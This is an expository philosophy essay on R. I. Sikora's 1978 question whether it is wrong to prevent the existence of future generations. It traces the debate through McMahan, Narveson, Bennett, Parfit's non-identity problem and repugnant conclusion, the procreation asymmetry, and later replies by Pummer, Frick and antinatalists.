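# Sikora's Question: Is It Wrong to Prevent the Existence of Future Generations?

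## The question in 1978 and the case that no one is wronged

R. I. Sikora's essay *Is It Wrong to Prevent the Existence of Future Generations?* (1978) belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about whether people come to exist, how many, and which ones. Sikora, of the University of British Columbia, held that it is wrong, other things being equal, to prevent the existence of people who would mostly be happy. In this debate, "other things being equal" means that existing people neither gain nor lose overall from the choice.

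Suppose that everyone alive decides, without being forced or deceived, to have no children, and that the last generation lives as comfortably as it would have with children. Has anyone acted wrongly? In a version by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, people can take a pill that makes them as well off as they can be but also infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, assigns numbers to this version. Existing people live at level 8 if many of them refuse the pill and at level 10 if all of them take it, but if all take it, a great many later people who would have lived at level 10 never exist. Sikora's question leaves out the gain to the living, so the only difference is that the later people never exist.

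The essay is on pages 112 to 166 of Sikora and Barry's *Obligations to Future Generations* (1978), a collection of eleven essays. It is the last essay in a part titled "Should intrinsic value be placed on the preservation of mankind?" Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from its use to anyone. The contributors to the other part take the existence and number of future people as given and ask only what we owe them. In *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of the book in *Ethics* that runs to more than thirty pages, McMahan (1981) called Sikora's essay probably the richest and most provocative of the eleven. The account of Sikora's views here relies on that review, which quotes the essay with page numbers.

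A future person does not exist yet but will, while a possible person might or might not come to exist, depending on what someone does. The childless generation takes nothing from any future person, because there are none; the people it prevents from existing are merely possible. A wretched life is one that is worse for the person who lives it than no life at all. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, regardless of who has it or how many people share it.

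On the total view, the last generation clearly does wrong, provided its descendants would have been happy. But the view also makes remaining childless normally wrong, and it can favour a larger population in which everyone is worse off. It leads to what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some far larger one with lives barely worth living would be better. Sikora's opponents in the volume wanted a moral theory without these results.

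### Narveson and the child who is never born

Jan Narveson offered the most developed alternative. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he addressed a common objection to utilitarianism, that it obliges us to have as many happy children as we can. He thought the objection misread the principle that everyone should be as happy as possible. The principle, he argued, means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, and this doesn't require us to create more people.

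He illustrated the mistake with a king of an invented country, Fervia, who tells his subjects that the happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the kingdom. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. A happy baby raises the average in the same way. The baby isn't happier as a result of being born either, because there is no other condition of that same child to compare with.

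Narveson still has to explain why it is wrong to have a wretched child if birth makes nobody better or worse off. His answer depends on what counts as breaching a duty. Under the duty to relieve suffering, if any person is suffering, you should reduce that person's suffering. You breach this duty only if there actually is someone who suffers and whom you fail to help. A childless couple therefore breach no duty to make their child happy, because they have no child. A couple who knowingly have a child in incurable pain do breach the duty to relieve suffering, because their child exists and suffers, and they fail to relieve the pain.

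Narveson saw that if we had a duty to make people as happy as possible, nearly every birth would breach it, since hardly any child will be that happy. He took this as a reason to deny that we have such a duty. He closed the paper by asking whether a universe with people in it would be morally better than one without. He thought that on utilitarian grounds it would not, though we may prefer it as a matter of taste.

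McMahan gave this pattern of judgement its current name, the Asymmetry. According to it, the fact that someone would have a wretched life is a strong reason not to create them, but the fact that someone would have a happy life is at most a weak reason to create them. His wording leaves open what kind of reason is missing. A requiring reason can make it wrong not to act, while a permitting reason can only make it all right to act despite reasons against doing so. The prospect of a happy life might give us a permitting reason to create someone without giving us a requiring one.

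By 1978 Narveson had turned his position into three principles, which McMahan quotes from pages 55 and 56 of the volume. In paraphrase:

1. Do not add people at the expense of those who will exist otherwise, even if the total of well-being would rise.
2. Do add people if the benefit to everyone except the newcomer exceeds the cost to everyone including the newcomer, and the balance beats that of any alternative which adds nobody.
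3. Within these limits, leave the matter to the would-be parents, except that if they are choosing between possible children they should have the happier one.

The Asymmetry follows from how principle 2 counts benefits and costs. Suppose a new child would make no difference to anyone else. If its life would contain 50 units of happiness, none of that happiness counts as a benefit, so there is no reason under the principle to have the child. But 50 units of misery would all count as a cost, and there would be a case for having the child only if other people gained more than 50 units.

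McMahan objects that Narveson cannot hold both this principle and his older claim, which he still affirmed in 1978, that conceiving someone neither benefits nor harms that person (p. 48). If so, being created cannot be bad for the newcomer. Nor can Narveson treat the newcomer's misery as simply bad for the world, because he accepts the person-affecting restriction, the rule that only effects on people for better or worse count morally.

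McMahan suggests that Narveson really relies on a demand for a complainant, meaning that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some actual person. Once we allow that being conceived can be good or bad for someone, the person-affecting restriction can be read in two ways, and only the narrow version keeps this demand. On the narrow version, an act is worse for people only if it is worse for someone who exists, now or later. This implies the whole Asymmetry, because a wretched child has a complaint, while a happy child whom nobody conceives does not exist to make one. On the broad version, an act is worse for people whenever an alternative would have been better for people, even if no one exists to complain, so no asymmetry follows.

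Roberts has given the complainant idea its most careful recent form. She grants McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sake, and even that a happy person who never exists suffers a loss. But on her "loss distinction thesis" a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome. The wretched child's loss therefore counts against creating the child, while the happy child's loss doesn't count against the outcome in which that child never exists. The thesis shows that the position is consistent, even with generous assumptions about possible people. It is harder to say whether it explains the Asymmetry or just restates it.

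### Bennett's rule

Jonathan Bennett reached the same conclusion with a single rule: whether an action is obligatory depends only on the utilities (the happiness and misery) of the people who would exist if the action were *not* performed (p. 62).

Under this rule, a happy child's happiness cannot create an obligation to conceive it, because the child does not exist if the couple do not conceive. A wretched child's misery can count because a prohibition has to be stated as an obligation not to do something, so the action to assess is *not conceiving*. If the couple fail to perform that action, they conceive and the child exists. Its misery then counts and can make not conceiving obligatory. The people an act would create can therefore count against the act but never in favour of requiring it.

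Bennett had two reasons for the rule. The main one was that it is harmless, which depends on whether it has bad consequences elsewhere. The other was a diagnosis of his opponents. He wrote that they deplore not only the situation where a person lacks happiness, but also one where "some happiness lacks a person". The philosopher Ralf Bader later used this passage as the epigraph to *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, which argues that impersonal versions of utilitarianism treat people as containers for something else that matters.

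McMahan turns this line around by asking whether, when we approve of a couple's decision not to have a wretched child, we are welcoming a situation in which some misery lacks a person. Bennett (1978), in *On Maximizing Happiness*, offers an answer of sorts: creating a miserable person is wrong because, if one does it, there will be real misery for an actual person. But it is equally true that if one creates a happy child, there will be real happiness for an actual person. Something other than the distinction between actual and possible people has to explain why only the first conditional matters.

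### Doing wrong and wronging someone

The claim that the last generation wrongs nobody is different from the claim that it does nothing wrong. The first is hard to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* states that preventing someone's existence does not harm that possible person's hypothetical interests. To get from the first claim to the second, one needs the further premise that every wrong act wrongs somebody. Thomas Schwartz, whose essay opens the volume, asserts this premise, claiming that we cannot be morally required to adopt a policy unless we owe it to someone (pp. 11–12). According to McMahan, the only support Schwartz offers is that he cannot see how it could be otherwise.

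McMahan traces the premise to a confusion between two senses of "obligation". In the narrow sense, we owe an obligation to particular people, as a borrower owes a lender. In the wide sense, which utilitarians favour, an obligation is any moral reason for acting. Showing that nobody owes a merely possible person anything in the narrow sense does not settle whether there are obligations in the wide sense.

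The same distinction also answers what Sikora called the "possible persons objection" to the total view. In 1978 he phrased it as the objection that the total view gives us obligations "relating to" or "concerning" possible persons. McMahan saw nothing wrong with that, since any theory might in some circumstance make it a duty to have a child. Narveson's second principle does so when other people would gain enough. The objection has force only in the form Sikora had given it in an earlier paper, *Utilitarianism* (1975), that we cannot *owe* obligations to possible people. But that version fails too, because a utilitarian who ought to produce the greatest sum of well-being does not owe this to the people who will have that well-being, or to anyone else.

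Narveson later separated the two questions. In *Population and Having Children Now*, written after he had given up utilitarianism, he still denies that parents confer anything on a child by creating it, because there is no one to confer it on. But he answers "of course!" when asked whether the happy life a child would lead is, as it stands, a good reason for having the child, though he denies that anyone may force people to have children for that reason. His answer is far from his indifference in 1967, but it doesn't require him to change his account of benefit.

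### Can conception benefit anyone?

If being conceived can benefit a person, then even someone who cares only about effects on people has a reason against childlessness. Narveson denies that it can, relying on the comparative view that we can judge an effect on someone's welfare only against an alternative that would be better or worse for that person. A simple form of this view implausibly implies that saving a life benefits nobody, because death is not a condition in which anyone is badly off.

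In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), Parfit separated two arguments that he found mixed together in Narveson. The first is that we cannot compare a life with non-existence. If so, saving someone's life cannot benefit them either. The second is that without conception there is no person to compare with the one who is alive. This shows at most that nobody suffers from not being conceived. It does not apply when someone is conceived, because then there is a person to refer to.

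McMahan revises the comparative view so that death can be worse for the one who dies, but then finds a paradox, because whether conception benefits someone seems to depend on whether it takes place. A living woman can say that never having been conceived would have been worse for her, so her conception was better for her. People do make such comparisons, and McMahan cites Job cursing the night of his conception. But when her parents are deciding whether to conceive her, there will be nobody for whom it is worse if they don't, so conceiving her cannot be better for her.

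McMahan thought this reasoning obscure and preferred a simpler answer that requires no comparison: conception can be *good* for a person without being *better* for that person than the alternative. Narveson had objected that any such view must assign non-existence a value of zero, as if someone were in that state, neither happy nor unhappy. McMahan replied that the zero means only that there was nothing to count before the life began, not that anyone existed in a neutral state.

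He has since adopted the noncomparative view outright. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, reasons that if existing were better for a person, never existing would have to be worse for that person, and nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. Saying that existing is good for a person has no such implication. The matter is still open. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, gives reasons to be dissatisfied with both this view and its main rival, which holds that a good life is better for a person than non-existence and a bad life is worse.

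L. W. Sumner, another contributor to the volume, held that the benefit of being conceived is only a fraction of the happiness that follows. He compared conception to a vote. If a candidate needs 100 votes and gets exactly 100, each vote is necessary for victory, but it would be absurd to credit each with the whole victory, so each gets credit for a hundredth. McMahan answers that taking one vote away does not leave 99 per cent of a victory. Sumner's method suits a collection to which 100 people each give a dollar, because losing one dollar leaves the other 99 as useful as before.

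Sikora pressed a related objection, which McMahan restates with a simpler example. Suppose that at equal cost you can either conceive a child who will enjoy 60 units of happiness or give an existing person 5 units, and that Sumner's method credits conception with only 3 of the 60. Someone trying to do the most good would then have to benefit the existing person. That can't be right, because an agent needs to know what difference the act makes, and a fair division of the credit among parents, teachers and doctors does not measure that. McMahan concludes, "if only by default", that conception benefits a person by the whole balance of good over bad in the life. But then the broad version of the person-affecting restriction has the same implications as the total view, as Parfit had claimed, and only the narrow version lets Narveson avoid them.

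### The identity problem

The narrow version has a serious difficulty of its own. Parfit introduced it with the example of a woman who has a temporary illness. Any child she conceives now will have a handicap, though a life still worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child. It seems clear that she should wait, but the later child would be a different person, from a different egg and sperm. If she doesn't wait, the handicapped child cannot say that waiting would have been better for him, because he would never have existed.

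A larger-scale example is a Short Term Policy that slightly raises the quality of life for three generations, lowers it for the fourth and lowers it greatly for several after that. A major policy changes who marries whom and when they conceive. Parfit remarks that even a fuel crisis alters the timing of many conceptions. By the time the decline sets in, everyone alive owes their existence to the policy that caused it. So long as their lives are worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, and it is better for people now. This is the identity problem, now usually called the non-identity problem. If a policy can be wrong only when someone has a complaint against it, the decline doesn't count against this one at all.

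Narveson had tried to answer this point with his third principle, that parents should choose the happier of two possible children. McMahan objects that a person-affecting theory cannot support this principle, because a couple who have the less happy child make nobody worse off. The principle also doesn't give population planners what they would need, because it doesn't specify which group is "the happier one" when one policy would create a large group with more total happiness and another would create a smaller, entirely different group with a higher average.

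Bennett's rule does no better. To decide whether we are obliged to adopt the alternative, the Long Term Policy, it counts only the people who would exist if we did not adopt it. These are the present generation, who do better without it, and the later people of the Short Term Policy, who would not exist with it. None of them would gain from the Long Term Policy, so the rule does not make it obligatory. The rule is therefore not harmless, and it loses its main support.

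Only Schwartz endorses the result. The central thesis of his essay, which he later qualifies, is that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the further future. Sikora writes that any theory with this sort of consequence "can be dismissed out of hand" (p. 126). McMahan rejects the thesis almost as quickly, arguing that we should give up Schwartz's undefended premise about owing rather than accept what follows from it.

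This is a strong argument that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, but a weaker argument against choosing to be the last generation. The woman in Parfit's case chooses which of two children to have, while the last generation chooses whether to have descendants at all. One can believe that if someone is going to exist, it is better for it to be the happier person, and still see nothing to regret if no one comes to exist. Sikora therefore needed a separate argument, which he based on the wretched lives that any large new population would almost certainly include.

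## Sikora's argument from the unhappy minority, and the answers to it

Sikora's argument begins with a fact that his opponents also accept: when very many people are born, some of them have terrible lives. McMahan reports the argument in a few sentences, which amount to five steps:

1. Any large group of people we might add to the world will almost certainly include some with wretched lives.
2. Those wretched lives count against adding the group.
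3. If the happy lives do not count in favour of adding it, then nothing does, other things being equal, and so it is wrong to add any large group.
4. It is absurd to think that adding a large group is always wrong in this way.
5. So the happy lives count in favour.

Suppose there would be a million new people, 99 per cent of them with lives worth +50 and 1 per cent with lives worth −50. The 990,000 happy lives add up to +49,500,000 and the 10,000 wretched ones to −500,000. If we count everyone, the group scores +49,000,000. If we count only the misery, it scores −500,000. Even if only one of the million lives were wretched, the second method would give a score of −50, because it leaves out the happy lives.

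Narveson's second principle, which counts only the newcomers' misery, gives the score of −500,000. But Sikora needs a unit of happiness to count for only slightly more than one ninety-ninth of a unit of misery for the group's score to be positive. He offered the argument in support of the total view, on which the two count equally, and it falls far short of showing that they do.

One could deny step 2 and hold that the wretched lives don't count against the group either. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, discusses a version of this view based on David Heyd's claim that only individuals who are actual at some time matter morally. Some early defenders of person-affecting theories tried to soften its consequences by noting that we would have to end a miserable life as soon as it began. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People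 to Exist*, answers that often we could not end it until after much suffering. Most of Sikora's critics have therefore accepted step 2 and looked for the mistake elsewhere.

### The wishes of parents

McMahan's own reply in 1981 was that other things are seldom equal. People want children, and satisfying that wish might offset the misery of the few. In the example, the misery comes to half a unit per birth, so parents who each gained more than that would outweigh it, if we may set their gain against a child's suffering. Sikora's claim that adding a large group would *in practice* always be wrong therefore fails. McMahan complains that Sikora tends to overlook the words "other things being equal" (he cites p. 141).

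If we count the effects on existing people, the argument applies only to special cases, such as one in which existing people are indifferent to the newcomers. We also have to set aside any right to have children. McMahan shared Sikora's reaction to such a case, though he did not expect everyone to do so. He found it implausible that adding a large and mostly happy group would be wrong when the effects on existing people balance out.

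McMahan's later work gives a reason not to rely on the parents' wishes. If a child's happiness counted for nothing, he argues, having a child would be essentially selfish, and we could justify it only if other people gained enough to outweigh all the bad things in the child's life. Hardly anyone thinks of having children that way. People who believe it is all right to have children usually believe that the good in the child's life makes up for the bad *for the child*. The appeal to the parents' wishes therefore gives the wrong reason for a verdict that is right in many actual cases.

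### One child instead of a million

In a footnote to the 1981 review, McMahan added two variants, each about a single child, that he thought might be even more compelling than the original.

In one variant of the argument, any child will suffer to some extent, and this counts against conceiving it. Unless the child's happiness can cancel the suffering, it is always wrong, other things being equal, to have a child. A child with 60 units of good in its life and 10 of bad would score −10, because only the bad would count. But if happiness can cancel suffering, McMahan continued, it should also count as a reason in favour of conceiving the child.

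The other variant concerns the small risk that any child will have a wretched life. With the odds used above, this risk has an expected value of −0.5 (1 per cent of −50), while the chance of a happy life has an expected value of +49.5. If only the risk of misery counts, no couple may have a child. If the chance of happiness can outweigh that risk, it should also be a reason to have the child.

The variant about ordinary suffering is harder to resist than Sikora's original. We often accept pain for the sake of something better in the same life, as when we have an operation to live longer. But in the large group, the happiness of some people has to make up for the misery of others, who get nothing from it. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, illustrates this with two cases. In the first, you could create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months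 of suffering. In the second, you could press a button that creates both Albert, who would have 60 years of happiness, and Zara, who would have six months of suffering and no happiness. The totals are the same, yet many people would create Amy and refuse to press the button.

Pummer agrees that happiness does more to justify suffering when both belong to the same person, but he thinks other people's happiness does something too. If you could create billions of very happy people on a distant planet only by also creating one person whose life would be barely wretched, it seems to him permissible to do so. This is Sikora's step 4 with a far higher ratio of happy people to wretched ones.

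The variant about risk connects the single child with the group. If a million couples each run a 1 per cent risk, the result will almost certainly be a group much like the one in the example, with about 10,000 wretched lives. Someone who allows each couple to take the risk but condemns creating the group has to explain why the group is wrong when each risk is not. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) proposes principles that reduce choices under uncertainty to choices without it, and choices affecting many people to choices affecting one. On principles like these, the risky birth and the mixed group are not separate problems.

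### Offsetting misery without giving a reason

Both variants depend on the word "also". The claim that happiness can make up for misery is different from the claim that it gives us a reason to create the person who would have it. In his footnote, McMahan moves from the first claim to the second without argument.

In 2009 he himself distinguished two functions that the good things in a possible life might have. They might have a "canceling function", offsetting the bad things in that life, or a "reason-giving function", counting in favour of creating the person. He argued that the Asymmetry presupposes that they have only the canceling function. In the life with 60 units of good and 10 of bad, 10 units of good would then offset the bad and the other 50 would have no effect, so having the child would be permissible but there would be no reason to. If one person's happiness can also offset another's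 misery, then step 3 is false, because creating Sikora's large group is permissible in the same way, even if the happy lives give no one a reason to create it.

McMahan called this combination "strikingly ad hoc". When we benefit people who already exist, the benefit both offsets harms and gives us a reason to act. He asked why it should only offset harms when the beneficiary doesn't exist yet. One possible answer was the familiar belief that it is worse to harm someone than to fail to provide an equal benefit, since creating a wretched person is a kind of harming and not creating a happy one is a kind of failing to benefit. But that belief only weakens the reason to benefit people. It therefore supports only the "Weak Asymmetry", on which there is some reason to create happy people, though it is not as strong as the reason against creating equally wretched ones. That would be enough for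 Sikora's step 5.

In his 2013 paper, McMahan went further and argued that happiness does more than offset misery. Suppose you can cause one person to exist who will live happily to 80, or let a different person exist who will live equally happily to 60. Most people think it is better to choose the longer life. If happiness only offset misery, the extra twenty years would make no difference, because there would be no misery left to offset. So the happiness in a life gives us a reason to choose it, at least when the alternative is a worse life.

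McMahan tried to show that happiness must also give us a reason to create someone when the alternative is to create nobody. Suppose that creating a third person, who would also live happily to 80, is no better than creating nobody. That life is just as good as the 80-year life in the earlier choice, which was better than the 60-year life. Creating someone who lives happily to 60 then seems to be worse than creating nobody, which is plainly false. McMahan concedes, however, that the comparisons may be too rough for this reasoning. Two outcomes can fail to be exactly equal in value even though neither is better than the other, and in that case the conclusion does not follow. He is left with a presumption that happiness gives a reason in both kinds of choice. Glover had remarked that a policy of picking the best apples does not commit you to picking as many as possible. McMahan replies that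 if you had no reason to pick apples, you would have no reason to pick better ones.

That reply doesn't fit promises so easily. You may have no reason to make a promise, but once you make one, you have a reason to keep it. Frick (2020) applies this point to procreation in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. He argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and that it is a mistake to think of well-being as something to promote. Creating a wretched person is then like making a promise you will break, while declining to create a happy person is like declining to make a promise you would have kept. This gives a principled basis for treating the two cases differently. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticize the account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but consider it more plausible than its predecessors.

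Other critics attack its foundations. Aaron (2022) argues that the supposed parallels fail, and that even if we must benefit people for their own sake, it doesn't follow that there is no reason to create happy people. *Against Conditional Beneficence* likewise argues that Frick conflates reasons directed at individuals with reasons that apply only if those individuals exist.

The comparison with promising does not by itself answer Sikora either. Someone who makes a million promises, knowing that 10,000 will be broken, cannot excuse this by pointing to the 990,000 that will be kept. If happy lives are like kept promises, they satisfy a demand but do not offset the wretched lives. A defender of conditional reasons therefore needs a further principle to explain why creating the group may be all right.

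### Permission without a requirement

Pummer uses permitting reasons to supply a principle of this kind. You have such a reason to keep your legs when you could save a stranger only by losing them. Pummer holds that the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. Amy's six months of suffering count against creating her, but her 60 years of happiness make it all right to create her anyway.

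He bases the difference on the complainant idea, and adds that Amy, who could complain of her suffering, could also be grateful for her happiness. Pummer applies the same idea to risk, and rejects the claim that a 99 per cent chance of doing something merely permissible cannot justify a 1 per cent chance of doing something wrong. A small chance of suffering gives a weak requiring reason, and a large chance of happiness gives a strong permitting reason. Thomas also thinks that happy lives give permitting reasons, but, as Pummer reads him, reasons depend on how good a life is overall. Amy's suffering then gives no requiring reason against creating her, because her life as a whole is good, so McMahan's variant about ordinary suffering does not arise.

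This is the best reply to Sikora so far, but it concedes that step 5, taken literally, is true. Pummer's permitting reasons also count *in favour* of what they permit, so the happy lives count in favour of creating the group. Sikora's larger conclusion, that it is wrong to prevent the existence of happy people, still does not follow, because it would need a requiring reason.

The reply has other problems. Pummer has to assume that we never have a requiring reason to do something merely because it would make the world better, which no utilitarian will accept. He also has to say how far one person's happiness can justify another person's misery. He suspects that it is permissible to create someone who will suffer for 60 years if this is a side effect of creating billions of very happy people, but he denies this when the others would be only marginally happy, however many there are. That seems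 right to many people, but it is hard to state a principle that separates the permissible cases from the impermissible ones.

Pummer adds to his view that if you are going to create Amy, you should give her 60 happy years rather than 40, since she could complain of the shorter life. This addition raises a technical difficulty when there are three options. In A, Amy lives at level 100 and Bobby at 50. In B, Bobby lives at 100 and Carley at 50. In C, Carley lives at 100 and Amy at 50. Amy's complaint favours A over C, Bobby's favours B over A, and Carley's favours C over B. The addition therefore seems to make every option wrong, although none of them looks wrong. Pummer lists several possible solutions, such as choosing the option that is defeated by the smallest margin, but does not settle on any of them.

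### Accepting the supposed absurdity

Some philosophers deny step 4. David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist (someone who thinks it is wrong to create people), argues that the absence of a good thing is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it, and nobody is deprived by never existing. On his view, the good things in a possible life therefore give us no reason to create it and cannot offset the bad things. Since every life contains something bad, it is always bad to create someone unless other people gain enough. Benatar thus accepts what Sikora called absurd, even for a single child who would be very happy.

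One clear advantage of his position, as McMahan acknowledges, is that it may be more consistent to deny that happiness has either role in decisions about procreation than to accept one and reject the other. Sikora's argument has no force against someone who finds the conclusion credible. Those who don't find it credible face the problem even when they are discussing what is good for a person. Nebel, for example, tries to explain how a wretched life could be worse for someone than nonexistence even though a happy life is not better than not existing, and he has to answer the charge that this view is unacceptably antinatalist.

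McMahan (2013) argues directly against Benatar, using a case in which two couples want contraception and you can supply only one. The first couple's child would live for about two years in unremitting pain. The second couple's child would probably live happily for more than 80 years, but would suffer slightly more harm in total than the first. McMahan argues that, on Benatar's view, you should give the contraception to the second couple, which would let the child in agony come into existence. This is a powerful objection to simply adding up harms. An antinatalist could respond by giving extra weight to intense and unrelieved suffering, but it would still be odd for the second child's 80 good years to be irrelevant.

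Christopher Belshaw argues for antinatalism on different grounds. He holds that pleasures matter only if someone desires them, while suffering matters regardless. A newborn baby has no desires about its future, so its pleasures cannot offset its pains. Belshaw accepts that we should end babies' lives if we thought only of the babies, but he adds that other people's interests are usually reason enough not to. McMahan finds no argument for such a sharp difference between good and bad. On Belshaw's view, even a greater pleasure an hour later does nothing to compensate a baby for a pain.

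In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) uses an argument much like Sikora's against Peter Singer. Singer wanted to show that creating a person with equally strong desires cannot make up for killing a person who wants to live. He proposed a "debit view" of preferences, on which a new desire is like a debt and satisfying it only pays the debt off. We don't make ourselves thirsty, for example, just because there is plenty of water. But on this view, even a person whose every desire was satisfied would have a life of only neutral value. Since some desires always go unsatisfied, nobody's life could be worth living, and it would be wrong to create anyone.

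Singer answered that happiness, love and knowledge are good whether or not anyone desires them. On his view, as on Sikora's, creating people is permissible only if something good in the new lives counts. McMahan raises a dilemma for this answer. If these goods can outweigh a new person's frustrated desires, they should also be able to outweigh an existing person's desire to go on living, so that we could replace people after all. If they can't outweigh the new person's frustrated desires, we are left with antinatalism. The dilemma works against a utilitarian, but someone who distinguishes between offsetting a person's own misery and outweighing another person's claims can escape it, just as Pummer's reader can accept the case of Amy while having doubts about Albert and Zara.

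### A weaker reason to create people

McMahan is now closer to Sikora's view than he was in 1981. In the 2024 paper, he holds that there is a moral reason to create people who would have good lives, but it is weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway. He thinks the reason not to create misery is much stronger, and nearly as strong as the reason not to inflict the same misery on an existing person.

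He admits that most people seem to reject even this weak reason to create. But their rejection may be poor evidence against it. Chappell, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, suggests that people resist a duty to have children because it would be enormously demanding. He notes that pregnancy alone is arguably a greater sacrifice than giving up a kidney. We can deny a duty to procreate without thinking that a happy life has no value, just as we can deny that we must give everything to the global poor without thinking that the poor don't matter. Sikora's condition that other things be equal removes this burden, but it may still influence people's intuitions.

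If happiness gives us a reason to create people, we have to weigh that reason against others. In the 2013 paper, McMahan compares creating someone who would live well for 80 years with saving someone who would live only two more years. Unless we discount the newcomer's happiness very steeply, it follows that we should create the newcomer and let the other person die, which few people would accept.

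McMahan's present view faces a further difficulty, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the "Sadistic Conclusion". If misery counts for more than happiness, a life that is worth living for the person who has it can still count against creating that person. Suppose that happiness has half the weight of misery. A life with 60 units of happiness and 50 of misery contains more happiness than misery, so it is worth living, but it scores 30 minus 50, or −20. Three such lives score −60, while one life with 50 units of misery and no happiness scores −50. It would then be worse to create three people with lives worth living than one person with nothing but misery. McMahan thinks it arguable that his view does not imply this, and he still considers his view the most plausible one about procreation.

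## Sikora's defence of the total view against the repugnant conclusion

If happiness and misery have equal weight, as Sikora thought, every life worth living adds value to the world, so the Sadistic Conclusion doesn't arise. But if each life adds its own balance of good over bad, we have the total view. McMahan remarked in 1981 that we are led back to that view if we accept that possible people's happiness gives us reasons to create them that are as strong as our reasons against creating misery.

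The trouble with adding up lives is that enough extra people can make up for any loss of quality. Suppose ten billion people all live at level 100, for a total of 1,000 billion. Two thousand billion people at level 1 would have twice that total, so on the total view their world is better. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, calls the first world A and the second Z. He imagines the lives in Z as painless but drab, containing only "muzak and potatoes", and compares Z to a vast heap of bottles, each holding one drop of milk.

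Parfit thought this was a better objection to the total view than Robert Nozick's "Utility Monster", an imagined being who gets so much happiness from any resource that everyone else should be sacrificed to it. Parfit replied that we can't imagine a life millions of times more worth living than ours, so we can't test a principle against one. But we can easily imagine a drab life, and to imagine Z we need only add that there are a great many such lives.

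One obvious way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is the average view, on which the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. McMahan found that its most defensible version averages over everyone who ever lives, so whether to have a child now depends partly on how well people lived in the Stone Age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives a worse result, that in a world containing one person in constant torment, replacing that person with millions of people in very slightly less torment would be an improvement.

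### The survivors of a nuclear war

Sikora conceded that the total view "cannot escape Parfit's objection", but he tried to make the objection seem less serious. He first argued that most rival theories are open to it too. Suppose a nuclear war has left a small group of sterile survivors whose lives are barely worth living. They could repopulate the world, at some sacrifice to themselves, by raising a great number of test-tube babies, who would have quite happy lives.

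Suppose there are 1,000 survivors at +2. If they do nothing, the total is 2,000 and the average is 2. If they raise 100,000 children who will live at +60, their own level falls to −1, but the total rises to 5,999,000 and the average to about 59. A theory that says we may not require people to make sacrifices so that others can exist cannot require this sacrifice. Sikora concluded that such a theory must favour the world with very little happiness, and so is itself committed to the repugnant conclusion (p. 115).

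McMahan first replies that this is not the repugnant conclusion. In Parfit's comparison, the world of poor lives ranks higher because it has far more people and so a greater total of happiness. Here the world of poor lives has only 1,000 people, compared with 101,000 in the other world, and a tiny fraction of the happiness. The total view, which supposedly cannot avoid the repugnant conclusion, therefore implies that the survivors should raise the children.

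The case might still be a problem for the rival theories, whatever we call it. But McMahan suspects that two of its details influence our response. One is that humanity will die out if the survivors refuse. Many people think we should make sacrifices to prevent that, even if they don't think we should normally make sacrifices to create happy people. To remove this influence, McMahan suggests supposing that the survivors' world will recover gradually without any sacrifice, so that the only question is whether they must bring about a large, happy population sooner. The example is then much less persuasive.

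The other detail is the survivors' poverty. The sacrifice would make their lives no longer worth living, and a theory is hardly repugnant for not demanding that. Sikora says elsewhere in the essay that it is more appropriate to ask sacrifices of the well-off than of the badly off (p. 122). He could have made the survivors richer, with lives at +20 that would fall to +17. But then lives in the world without the children would not be barely tolerable, and the case would no longer resemble Parfit's.

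McMahan adds that the rival theories don't require the sacrifice but allow survivors to make it if they want to, though Narveson's first principle would seem to need an exception to permit this. These theories also don't rank the childless world as better. They are concerned with what the change would do to the people who undergo it, whereas the total view ranks Z above A outright. McMahan grants that Sikora's argument has some force, but he thinks it is much weaker than the objection it was meant to match.

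### Whether the crowded world is like ours

Sikora's second defence was that the crowded world would be no worse than the actual one, so the repugnant conclusion is "something we can live with after all" (p. 116). This defence depends on a hedonistic measure, by which a life is worth living only if it contains more happiness than unhappiness. Sikora thought that the average life today is only just worth living by that measure.

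McMahan found this very hard to believe. If the average is only just above zero, nearly everyone below it has a life that isn't worth having, and Sikora must say that these people are mistaken to value their lives. Sikora admitted that on a different measure a life could be unhappy on balance and still worth living. In that case, even if he was right about how much happiness the actual world contains, it could be far better than the crowded one.

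In any case, McMahan argued, the defence misses the point. We are repelled by the claim that the crowded world is *better* than one where everyone is much better off, not by the crowded world itself. If Sikora is right about the actual world, we can compare ten billion people living as we do, at level 1, with one billion people at level 9.9. The totals are 10 billion and 9.9 billion, so the total view ranks the second world lower, though everyone in it is almost ten times as well off. The familiarity of the first world does not make this ranking easier to accept.

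Later defenders of the conclusion have nevertheless relied heavily on Sikora's comparison. In *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?*, Ryberg (1996) credits Sikora as one of the few who had already suggested that the conclusion isn't repugnant. Ryberg later wrote that a life worth living is "not much different from a normal privileged life". In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) likewise suggests that people in Z may have ordinary lives whose ups and downs almost cancel out, and that we may overestimate the value of our own.

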